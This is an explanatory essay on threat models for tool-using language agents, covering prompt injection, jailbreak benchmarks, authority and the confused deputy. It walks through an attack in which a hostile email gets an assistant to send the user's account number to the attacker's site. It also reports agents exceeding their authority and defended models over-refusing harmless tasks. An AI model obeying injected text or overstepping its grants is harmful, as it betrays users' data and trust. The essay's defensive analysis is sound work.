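# Formal threat models for language agents that take actions, and why text-generation threat models do not fit them

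## What a threat model is and how a language model comes to take actions

A threat model describes the attacks a system has to withstand. It specifies what an attacker wants, what the attacker can reach and know, and what would count as success. When researchers began writing threat models for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they mostly had in mind a system that takes in text and returns text, so the worst outcome they considered was a bad answer.

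Many of the same models now work as agents. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model requests actions, the program carries them out and returns the results, and the model requests more. Agents send email, pay bills and edit files. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu et al., 2026), a survey of 247 papers, lists misused tool privileges, corrupted stored data and harmful outside actions among the failures that agents introduce beyond unsafe text.

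### The four parts of a threat model

For much of the 2010s, machine learning researchers published defences against adversarial examples, inputs such as slightly altered photographs that make a classifier give the wrong label. Other researchers quickly broke most of these defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) responded with a guide to testing, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which treats the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

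We can test the claim that a classifier is secure only if we first specify which attacks it covers. Without such limits, a critic can refute the claim by flipping bits in the classifier's stored weights, and a defender can rescue it by ruling out any attack after seeing it. One testable claim is that changing an image by less than a stated amount will not alter its label. Someone who then fools the classifier with a larger change has learned something useful about it but has not broken the defence.

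Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts attacks in much the same way in its official taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds persistence, meaning whether the attacker gets a single interaction or a long campaign. No division is canonical. For agents, a workable one has four parts:

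- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's access and knowledge
- the success condition, which is the test that decides whether an attack worked
- the trusted components, which are the parts of the system that the defender assumes the attacker cannot subvert

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) give a fairly complete example of a threat model in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Their attacker wants an agent to carry out specific actions that its user never authorised. The attacker can write to something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, but cannot change the user's request or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The researchers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that security should not depend on keeping the design secret, so they assume the attacker knows how the whole system works. They vary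 whether the attacker has the model's weights or can only send it queries, and whether the attacker knows the exact task the user will set. An attack succeeds if a program finds that the attacker's action took place when it checks the environment state after the run, meaning the mailboxes, accounts and files that the agent's tools read and change. The researchers leave the trusted components mostly implicit.

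Changing one part of a threat model can change the verdict on a defence. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) remark in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that disputes over whether a defence works are often disputes over the threat model. In one example, testers planted instructions in material that a coding agent would read. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, they succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Someone could quote the first figure as evidence that the model is robust and the last as evidence that it is broken, although the two differ only in how many attempts the attacker gets.

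The success condition matters as much. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested several protected agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tools. For one agent, the benchmark's automatic checks counted 14 successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed the cases by hand and counted none. Across their tests, AgentDojo sometimes recorded a success when a policy had blocked the action, when the attacker had only altered some text, or when the attacker had got the agent to do something the policy allowed.

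Disagreements about trusted components are harder to spot, because people use the word "trusted" differently. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) define the trusted computing base as whatever the attacker cannot influence. They see a problem with including a language model in it, since a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through. *Trident* (2026), a design for protected agents, treats none of its language models as trusted, and all its guarantees depend on a conventional program that checks the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues, however, list the language model among the components they assume are trusted.

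These positions are mostly compatible. Costa and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the model, but they still expect hostile text to steer what it writes, and they too leave enforcement to ordinary code. *Trident* likewise assumes that the attacker cannot modify the model's weights.

### From text to action

A language model, including one used as an agent, takes a sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, and produces more tokens. To turn a model into an agent, a developer adds descriptions of functions, called tools, to the model's input. The model can then answer in ordinary prose or write a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Both are text, so the surrounding program checks which it has received and determines whether to run anything.

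Costa and colleagues describe this with a small formal model. A conversation is a list of messages of four kinds: text from the user (with the system prompt folded in), a tool call, the result of a tool, and a reply from the assistant. Write $\mathit{Msg}^*$ for such a list, $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the list of available tools and $\mathit{str}^*$ for a list of text strings. The language model $\mathcal{M}$ is then a function

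$$\mathcal{M} : \mathit{Msg}^* \times \mathcal{F}^* \to \mathsf{ToolCall}\ \mathcal{F}\ \mathit{str}^* \;\mid\; \mathsf{Assistant}\ \mathit{str}$$

where the bar means "or". It takes the history and the tools, and it returns a tool call or a reply. Each tool $f$ is a function of a different type:

$$f : \mathcal{D} \times \mathit{str}^* \to \mathcal{D} \times \mathit{str}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of possible datastores. A datastore formally represents the environment state, which is everything the tools can read or change. A tool takes the current datastore and some arguments, and returns a possibly altered datastore and a text result.

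Suppose a woman called Alice asks her assistant to summarise an email from a stranger. The loop runs like this:

1. The program starts a history containing Alice's request and passes it to the model along with the list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call asking for the email. Nothing has happened in Alice's mailbox yet.
3. The program runs the tool on the current datastore $d$ and gets back a new datastore $d'$ and the text of the email. If reading leaves no mark, $d'$ equals $d$. If the mail server flags the message as read, it doesn't.
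4. The program adds the tool call and its result to the history and queries the model again.
5. The model returns a summary as an ordinary reply, and the program shows it to Alice and stops.

A run's trace is the ordered record of its actions and observations. A longer task repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, and each new query includes the results of the earlier calls.

The type of a tool has the datastore $\mathcal{D}$ as both an input and an output, but the type of the model $\mathcal{M}$ does not include it, so the model cannot read or change the datastore directly. Its requests take effect only through a part of the program that Costa and colleagues call the planner, which decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Their basic planner runs every tool call the model requests. A stricter planner can refuse calls, and they use the planner to attach labels to data and check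 policies. A trusted program that allows or denies each tool call before it runs is a runtime monitor.

The program also determines what counts as an action. Even displaying a reply can be one. If the chat window automatically loads any image whose address appears in the reply, displaying the reply sends a request to a server, and the address can carry data. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a formal study of agents, has to rule this out by assuming that showing the user a reply has no effect that the attacker can see.

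The program stores the history as separate messages with known origins, but it flattens them into a single string before each query to the model. Hofer and colleagues explain that only markers in this string separate the user's text from a tool's result, since nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. The stranger's email therefore reaches the model through the same channel as Alice's request, and the model may follow instructions in either.

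Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ended up running as a command. Programmers solved this by setting the structure of a query before inserting the user's text. Narisetty and colleagues doubt that the same solution would work for language agents, because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data. An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a tool result, because its task may require following some of them. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against such attacks, gives the example of a message telling the agent to enter a confirmation code sent to its inbox.

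### Who writes the input and whom it harms

People use the names for attacks on language models somewhat inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one input. In a March 2024 blog post, Willison (2024) complained that people used the term when they meant jailbreaking. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, wrote that many readers took it to mean tricking a chatbot into something embarrassing. The attacks are easier to distinguish by who writes the hostile input and who is harmed by it.

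In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to make the model do something its safety policy forbids, such as giving dangerous instructions. The harm falls on other people affected by what the user does with the answer, and on the developer whose rules the user bypassed.

A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it aims to override the instructions of the operator, the business or person who deployed the model. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) studies a simple case in which an application owner places a secret in the system prompt and a user tries to talk the model into revealing it. The attack succeeds if the exact secret appears in a reply. The stakes are higher when the model is an agent. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), users reach an organisation's files and databases only through an agent, and the attacker is a user who tries to make the agent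 exceed that user's permissions.

An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties in the typical case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. The victim is usually the user, who has done nothing wrong, so the agent can't simply refuse the task, as a model can when it faces a jailbreak. If Alice's assistant refuses to summarise her email because the email contains an attack, it protects her data but doesn't do what she asked. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) treats blanket refusal as a failure for this reason.

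The categories overlap somewhat. The same person can type a jailbreak and a direct injection, sometimes in the same sentence. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which a user with no special privileges plants false records in an agent's long-term memory through normal conversation, and the agent later draws on them when it serves someone else. The attacker is a user, as in a jailbreak, but the victim is a different, innocent user, as in an indirect injection, so knowing who wrote the input is not enough to identify who is harmed.

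### Alice and the stranger's email

Alice's request becomes risky if the stranger is hostile. In a scenario Dongol uses as a test case, the assistant has looked up Alice's private account number and still has it in memory. It can also fetch web pages, though it doesn't need to do that to summarise an email. The stranger's email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the stranger's website, with the account number written into the web address.

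If the model follows the instruction, it writes a tool call that looks like any other. The program runs the call, which sends the number to the stranger's server in a request. Then the loop continues and Alice gets her summary.

The stranger needed the assistant to carry out this attack, since the stranger could only send an email and read the logs of a website. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents in shared workspaces, likewise assumes that the attacker cannot perform the harmful action directly and needs the victim's agent to do it. The assistant can do it because it combines what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found weaknesses of this kind, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack. Vendors fixed almost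 all of these weaknesses promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out.

In this scenario's threat model, the stranger's goal is to learn the account number. The stranger knows how the assistant works, can write the email and can see requests to one website, but cannot alter Alice's request, the program or the tools. The attack succeeds when a request carrying the number reaches that website. Alice, the program and the tools are trusted, and the language model is trusted only in the sense that nobody has tampered with it.

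Small changes make the case harder to judge. A runtime monitor might block the model's request for the page. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), another benchmark, records attempted tool calls separately from completed actions, so it would record this run as an attempt with no completed fetch. Or Alice might have asked the assistant to open any links in the email, in which case she would have authorised a fetch, though hardly one with her account number in the address. Dongol's formal criterion rejects the original assistant by comparing it with one that never follows the email's instructions. A test of the reply alone would pass the original assistant, since the reply can be an accurate summary.

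## The threat model for text generation

Researchers who study jailbreaks mostly share one threat model, which fits on a single line. Let $f$ be the system under attack, either a bare language model or a product with filters around it. (In the previous section $f$ stood for a single tool.) The attacker chooses a prompt $x$, and the system returns a text $y = f(x)$. A judge $J$, which may be a person or a program, then reads both. The attack succeeds if

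$$J(x, y) = 1,$$

which means that the judge calls $y$ a harmful answer to $x$. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, wrote the same thing as a search problem: find a prompt of any length whose response the judge accepts as meeting a given harmful goal.

Most jailbreaks disguise the request, so the threat model needs a second prompt. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a harmful request $x$ that the system would normally refuse. The attacker submits a disguised version $x'$ instead. The judge compares the response with $x$, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. The condition becomes $J(x, f(x')) = 1$, with $x' = x$ when the attacker uses no disguise.

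There is also an optimisation form, which Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, give in their survey of jailbreaks. The attacker fixes a target text in advance and looks for the input most likely to produce it:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \Pr\left[f(x) = y_{\text{target}}\right].$$

The threat model includes a probability because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The two forms are not equivalent, because a response can be harmful without matching the target, or open with the target and then contain nothing useful. In the JailbreakBench dataset, the target for each request is only an affirmative response to it, which serves as a convenient substitute for the judge's verdict.

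Neither formula specifies what the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues distinguish two cases. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read responses, but may adapt after each refusal and practise on another model. A white-box attacker also has the model's architecture, its parameters and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. JailbreakBench has an intermediate category for attackers who can see the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can see the training data, retrain the model or write the opening of its response.

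### Five unstated assumptions

The formula $J(x, y) = 1$ fully describes an attack only under several assumptions, which papers on jailbreaks often leave unstated.

- The user is the attacker. Whoever chooses $x$ also wants the harmful answer and gets to read it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list seven kinds of attacker, among them people who plant content in web pages, corrupt training data or tamper with software packages. Only two of the seven fit the formula easily: a user who sends prompts, and one who sends a great many and learns from the responses.
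- Harm is a function of the text. The judge receives two strings and nothing else. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) takes the strong view that the harm of content depends on the output alone, so that a piece of disinformation is equally harmful whoever requested it.
- One exchange is the unit, or at most one conversation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, a safety benchmark for chatbots, score one prompt and one response at a time. They acknowledge that this misses hazards that emerge over a long dialogue and the cumulative effects of repeated use. Xu and colleagues do cover attacks that take several turns, which fit if $x$ stands for everything the user types.
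- Nothing outside the conversation changes. The system takes in text and returns text. It has no counterpart to the datastore that Costa and colleagues pass in and out of every tool, so the formula cannot record that a mailbox has lost a message.
- The text does nothing until a person uses it. Instructions for making a poison hurt nobody while they sit on a screen. A filter can therefore wait until the response is complete, inspect it and still prevent all the harm.

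### Dangerous information

These assumptions are mostly right when the harm comes from dangerous information. Someone who wants to build a weapon types a question and reads the answer, and the danger depends largely on how much usable detail the answer contains.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that safety training had put too little weight on the content of the answer. They gave the company's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounded a little more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned to refuse based on the apparent intent of the request.

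Yuan and colleagues proposed training on the output instead, and OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. Each response receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is $h \cdot s$, so an unsafe answer with $s = 0$ receives no reward, however helpful it is. For requests about wrongdoing, the policy's test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not actionable instructions. In a comparison between two models that differed only in their safety training, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same.

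Even here, harm does not depend only on the output. Under the same policy, a model should refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information that it could give to anyone else. The judge therefore needs $x$ as well as $y$. Harm can also depend on what is already online. When Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) chose harmful requests for *HarmBench*, they considered whether an answer would give the user more than a search engine could. Neither complication is a serious problem for the text threat model, because the judge can read the prompt and what a search engine can find changes little during a test.

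### Why text attacks were easy to benchmark

To test a text attack, researchers need a list of harmful requests, a system to send them to and a way to score the responses. They don't have to build a simulated bank or restore its accounts after every run. They can also keep the responses and score them again when a better judge becomes available. For $N$ requests, the attack success rate is just an average:

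$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(x_i, f(x_i')\big).$$

The main benchmarks of this kind date from 2024. Before then, researchers had mostly tested attacks in their own ways, and Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers. They found that the number of tokens a model could generate before scoring, a seemingly minor choice, could change the success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the token limit, collected 510 harmful behaviours and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, finding that no attack or defence worked well everywhere.

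JailbreakBench followed with 100 behaviours and a public archive of attack prompts and responses. Chao and colleagues chose only behaviours that a model could carry out by generating text. This was sensible, since some older datasets contained requests that no model could fulfil, but it excluded any harm that requires an action.

Judging the responses was a bigger problem than choosing the requests. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many earlier judges had counted any response that was not an explicit refusal as a success, even if it contained no useful information.

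Souly and colleagues paid people to rate responses obtained with 17 jailbreak methods. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases tended to rank the worse methods above the better ones, and its rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.39. Their own judge gave no credit for a refusal and otherwise scored how specific and convincing the response was. A version they trained on such scores reached a correlation of 0.90. Their explanation for the gap was that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. Chao and colleagues also found that phrase matching agreed with experts on only 56% of 300 examples, while a suitably prompted language model agreed on about 91%.

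Even with a better judge, two attack success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the judge from the standard it is supposed to apply, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a company's policy. They define a probabilistic threat model for jailbreaking with three parts: that ideal standard, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on all three. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own accurately.

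They show why the standard must be defensible by giving a silly example, in which an attack succeeds if the response contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this rule perfectly, but the resulting number would not measure safety. Their definition makes the text threat model more precise, but the ideal standard still takes only a prompt and a response as input.

Researchers still use the text threat model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then in disguise. Their attacker sends a single prompt in a fresh session and cannot adapt. Disguising the requests raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

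Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. These models may be robust, but Maple and colleagues suggest that they may instead have failed to understand the disguised requests, or have recognised the disguise and refused regardless of what was inside. The automated judges also tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, so small differences between systems deserve little weight. Maple and colleagues explicitly exclude tool-using systems and attacks over several turns, so a small resilience gap is not evidence that an agent built on the same model is secure.

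### When an injection counts as a jailbreak

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, examined which findings about jailbreaks still apply to agents. They separate three properties and test each with different material:

- Harmful-prompt safety concerns plainly worded harmful requests. They measure it with 200 harmful prompts from a dataset called XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts show whether a defence also refuses legitimate requests.
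- Adversarial jailbreak robustness concerns the same kind of request after an attacker has worked on it. They combine 50 requests from AdvBench, an older dataset, with nine published attacks.
- Agent-level security concerns what happens in the agent's planning, memory and tool use, as well as in its final response. For this they use AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that an agent carries out with tools.

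The text threat model can express harmful-prompt safety, where $x' = x$, and jailbreak robustness, where $x'$ is a disguised version of $x$, but not agent-level security, because $f$ returns only the final response. Mia and colleagues therefore distinguish a final-response jailbreak from unsafe behaviour in a component of the agent. In their experiments, an agent could plan unsafely and still give a safe final response.

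Their threat model also gives the attacker more access. The black-box attacker can control outside content as well as the user's input, but cannot change the system prompt, the model's parameters or the infrastructure. They classify attacks separately by route and by aim. Hostile text can arrive through a user's prompt, a retrieved document, stored memory, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Through any of these routes, the attacker may try to bypass a safety policy, redirect the agent, steal data or cause an unauthorised action.

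Under their definition, a prompt injection counts as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy of the model or agent and thereby causes a prohibited outcome. That outcome can be a piece of text, a reasoning step, a stored record, a tool call or an executed action. Their study excludes injections that redirect an authorised task without bypassing such a policy.

This definition drops the assumption that the user is the attacker, and it allows for harm that is not text. It also leaves out cases that other researchers include. In Mao and colleagues' example of an agent jailbreak, a user asks an agent to put 20 apples in a shopping cart, and an attacker gets it to add 10 bananas. For Mia and colleagues, that would be a jailbreak only if an explicit safety policy prohibited it, and few safety policies would. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would call it a prompt injection, because they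 use that term whenever a system treats an attacker's content as instructions. They regard breaking a safety policy as one possible aim of an injection, alongside stealing data and misusing tools.

Mia and colleagues' rule requires a safeguard to bypass, so it suits a study of whether safeguards hold. But it makes the classification depend on the developer's written policy. The same hostile email could be a jailbreak against one agent and not against another that behaves identically but has a shorter policy.

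### Alice's case in the text threat model

In the running example, the stranger's email gets Alice's assistant to send her account number to the stranger's website, and she still receives her summary. If we take $x$ to be what the user types and $y$ to be the reply, the text threat model gives these values:

| Term | In a typical jailbreak | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's choice of $x$ | A disguised harmful request | No value: Alice writes $x$, and the stranger cannot change it |
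| Response $y$ | A harmful answer | An accurate summary |
| Target text $y_{\text{target}}$ | A reply the attacker wants | No value: the stranger does not need any particular reply |
| Verdict $J(x, y)$ | 1 | 0 |

Under this formula, no attack took place. The table omits the request that sent the account number to the stranger's server, because the formula has no term for it.

One possible repair is to let $x$ include everything the language model reads. This correctly represents the stranger as choosing part of $x$, but the response is still a harmless summary and the verdict is still 0.

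Mao and colleagues use a different formula for agents, borrowed from reinforcement learning, in which the attacker manipulates a reward function to make a different course of action optimal. The formula has a term for the state of the world at each step, but it fits Alice's case poorly because the stranger only sends an email and doesn't touch any reward function.

A more promising repair is to let $y$ be the tool call instead of the summary, since a tool call is also text. The judge would then receive a web address with a number in it. To reach the right verdict, it would need the information that the number is Alice's account number, that the website belongs to the stranger, and that Alice never asked for the number to be sent there. The string may not contain any of this information. If Alice had asked the assistant to submit her account number to that same website, the tool call could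 have been identical.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that no function of the output can decide whether an action is harmful, and that refusal training is therefore the wrong tool for agents. A judge that was also given Alice's instructions and told who owns the website might well decide her case correctly, but its verdict would then depend on more than $x$ and $y$.

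## Why the same action can be authorised or harmful

Two identical tool calls can differ in whether the agent had the authority to make them. An agent's authority is what the user or operator has permitted it to do for a given task. This is often narrower than what its credentials (its keys and account permissions) allow. For example, an assistant's credentials may let it delete every message in a mailbox when it has not been permitted to delete any.

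### The category-error argument

Developers made chatbots safer partly through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline unsafe requests. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, a position paper by Shawn Li and Yue Zhao from June 2026, calls it a category error to use the same method on agents. The argument has four steps:

1. The harm of content is a function of the output. If $\mathrm{out}(a)$ is the text a model emits, the harm is $h_c(\mathrm{out}(a))$, and withholding the text prevents it.
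2. The harm of an action is a relation. If $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ exercises and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the action goes too far when $\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$.
3. The text the model sees contains neither $A$ nor a dependable record of who gave each instruction.
4. Therefore no judge of text alone can decide whether an action is harmful, and training on text cannot teach a model to decide it.

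The paper's example is a tool call that deletes user 7731. Nothing in the call is offensive or dangerous to read. The deletion is routine if an administrator asked to close that account, but it is an attack if the request came from a sentence in a retrieved document that called it a "demonstration".

A judge that receives only the action cannot always tell whether it is authorised, however capable the judge is. Suppose grant $A_1$ covers an action $a$ and grant $A_2$ does not. The judge receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

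The paper makes a similar complaint about scoring. Many safety tests record whether a model refused malicious requests and complied with benign ones. Suppose two agents complete the same benign request, one with a tool that can reach a single folder and the other with a tool that can reach the whole account. They get the same score. The paper proposes to measure three things separately: competence $C$ (the agent did the task), restraint $R$ (it stayed within $A$) and resistance $B$ (it did not obey an attacker). An action is "aligned" if all three hold:

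$$S^*(a) = C(a) \land R(a) \land B(a).$$

The claim about content overlooks that a judge sometimes needs the prompt too, but this is a minor problem. The claim about actions needs more qualification, because a user can authorise an action that hurts someone else, such as sending threats, and then $\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A$ holds. The paper covers this case under resistance, which an agent fails if it obeys a malicious request. So exceeding authority is only one kind of harm an agent can do, and refusal is still useful when the user has bad intentions.

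An agent can also exceed its authority without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent deletes some of them, which turn out to be promotions. She loses nothing of value, but she had only asked for suggestions.

The weakest step is the claim that the relation is absent from the text, which the paper makes sometimes about the model's output and sometimes about its input. The claim is right about the output, because a tool call does not list what Alice allowed. But the input includes Alice's request, which is the best available evidence of what she authorised. A model asked to summarise an email has good grounds to conclude that she did not ask it to send her account number anywhere.

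### The three studies behind the argument

The paper rests its case on three studies, all from the same research group, with Li and Zhao among the authors of each.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign. In one test, each prompt contained two harmless exam questions. The Llama model trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%, and its accuracy dropped from 60% on the first to 5% on the second. Without this training, the model refused the second question only 4% of the time. Inserting a single word that is common in attacks, such as "override", raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%. Accuracy on harmless tasks from unfamiliar topics fell by up to 40%. The researchers conclude that the training mostly taught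 the models to recognise how attacks are usually worded rather than what attackers intend.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) then ran models with these defences as agents on 97 AgentDojo tasks. The defended models failed to produce a valid first action on 47–77% of tasks, compared with about 3% for undefended models. No tool had returned anything yet, so hostile content could not have been the cause. Models trained with StruQ mostly wrote malformed tool calls, while those trained with SecAlign refused to use the tools. SecAlign also raised the share of tasks on which the agent ran out of steps, from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama and from 49.5% to 99.0% for Mistral.

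The position paper reports this last result as a rise from 13% to as high as 99%, but the two figures come from different models, an undefended Llama and a defended Mistral. The first-step failures were also less serious than they sound. The Llama model trained with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but still completed 80.4% of them, only 6.2 percentage points fewer than the undefended model.

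The study claims that defence training made models less secure. On 289 attack prompts, the undefended Llama refused 82.7%, the StruQ version 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. For Mistral, however, StruQ raised the refusal rate from 12.8% to 18.0%. The test set was also designed partly around attacks that an undefended model refuses and a defended one completes, which may exaggerate Llama's drop. Some of the prompts ask for harmful text under a fictional pretext, so they test content safety and have little to do with authority.

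These two studies show fairly convincingly that two kinds of training damaged some models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are very small by 2026 standards. They are much weaker evidence that no training could work.

The remaining study, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models, with no attacker and no added defence training. It tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, would choose the least powerful option that could do a job. In one test, a model chose among 20 "skills", which are written instructions for handling a type of task. The models failed on 35.5–52.7% of 600 requests, nearly always by choosing a skill more powerful than necessary. In the other test, the model received the right skill, along with a document stating its limits, and chose from more than 50 tools. The models failed on 45.2–66.6% of 1,543 requests. When a broader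 tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details, failure rates reached 75.0–97.8%.

According to the position paper, models err towards more authority and abstain in under 1.5% of cases. But four of the ten models were above 1.5% in the tool test, and GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer 22.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was labelled as choosing too few tools on roughly a quarter of requests, which the benchmark does not count as a failure. The scoring also treats any tool outside the minimal set as excess privilege, even if the tool is harmless. The models do seem to choose too much authority too often, but the exact rates depend a lot on these scoring choices.

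### Putting the missing information back

Writing the missing authority into the text can reduce failures, but it does not reliably prevent them. In *FORTIS*, failures in choosing a skill fell to 3.3–16.7% when the request made the necessary authority nearly explicit. In the tool test, however, models still broke written limits about half the time. *FORTIS* concludes that the models had the information they needed in the context, and that the bottleneck is what they "treat as binding". This supports enforcing limits outside the model, as the position paper recommends, but it contradicts that paper's explanation that models overreach because nobody has shown them $A$.

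Stricter system prompts may not help much. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and found that a hardened system prompt reduced the use of undocumented tool parameters from 0.93% to 0.60%. The share of cases in which the model expressed unsafe intent in its reasoning rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%. The second figure measures what a model writes, so it may overstate how often the model would act unsafely.

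Another reply is to give the policy to the judge, as Zhang and colleagues did in their benchmark, AuthorizationBench. Each of its 286 tasks has a contract containing the user's instruction, the completion criteria and a list of actions that would exceed the user's authority. Claude Opus 5.5 read the contract and the record of each run and decided whether any listed action had occurred. On a sample of 100 runs, it agreed with a human annotator 97% of the time.

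So a language model can apply a statement of authority quite reliably once it has one. But the judge had an easy version of the problem, because the contract already listed the forbidden actions and the judge only had to recognise them. The researchers had done the harder work of identifying those actions beforehand, starting from 44 documented incidents in which an agent exceeded its authority.

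Developers can also train models to rank instructions by source, so that a user's request outranks text in a web page. This is often called an instruction hierarchy. Li and Zhao tested a related defence, Meta SecAlign, which has a separate input role for untrusted content. It completed 85.6% of the AgentDojo tasks, about as many as an undefended Llama model, and so avoided most of the loss in task completion that the other defences caused. But it refused 68.0% of the attack prompts, compared with 79.6% for the model it was built from.

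The position paper objects that such a role requires someone to have identified the hostile content already. This seems wrong, because the program that runs an agent can identify which messages came from tools and mark them all as untrusted without reading them. Still, a source label is not enough to determine what the agent may do. The agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds in emails, such as a request for a confirmation code, and Alice may ask for something that her employer has forbidden.

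The category-error argument supports a narrower conclusion than originally claimed. A judge needs the grant of authority to decide correctly, but may still decide wrongly with it.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists encountered the same problem long before language models. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory.

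Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called a program a confused deputy when someone else gets it to use its own permissions for the wrong purpose.

The compiler was acting for two parties. The company had given it permission to write statistics, and the user had asked it to save some output. It used the company's permission to open the billing file, which the user had chosen, and the operating system could not detect the mismatch.

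Hardy's solution was capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. To direct output to the billing file, the user would have had to hand over a token for that file, which the user did not have.

Alice's assistant is a confused deputy too. The stranger cannot read her account number, but the assistant can, and the stranger's email determines where the assistant sends it. Capabilities are harder to apply here because the assistant receives the stranger's words alongside Alice's and writes the tool call itself, whereas the compiler received a file name in a field reserved for that purpose. Once the assistant has written the call, it may be unclear who chose the destination.

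*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for agents based on the same idea: "Context informs; grants authorize." The assistant can learn from an email that a website exists, but the email cannot give it permission to send anything there. To enforce the rule, a system has to track where information came from as well as who has permission to use it.

### Permitted to the account but outside the task

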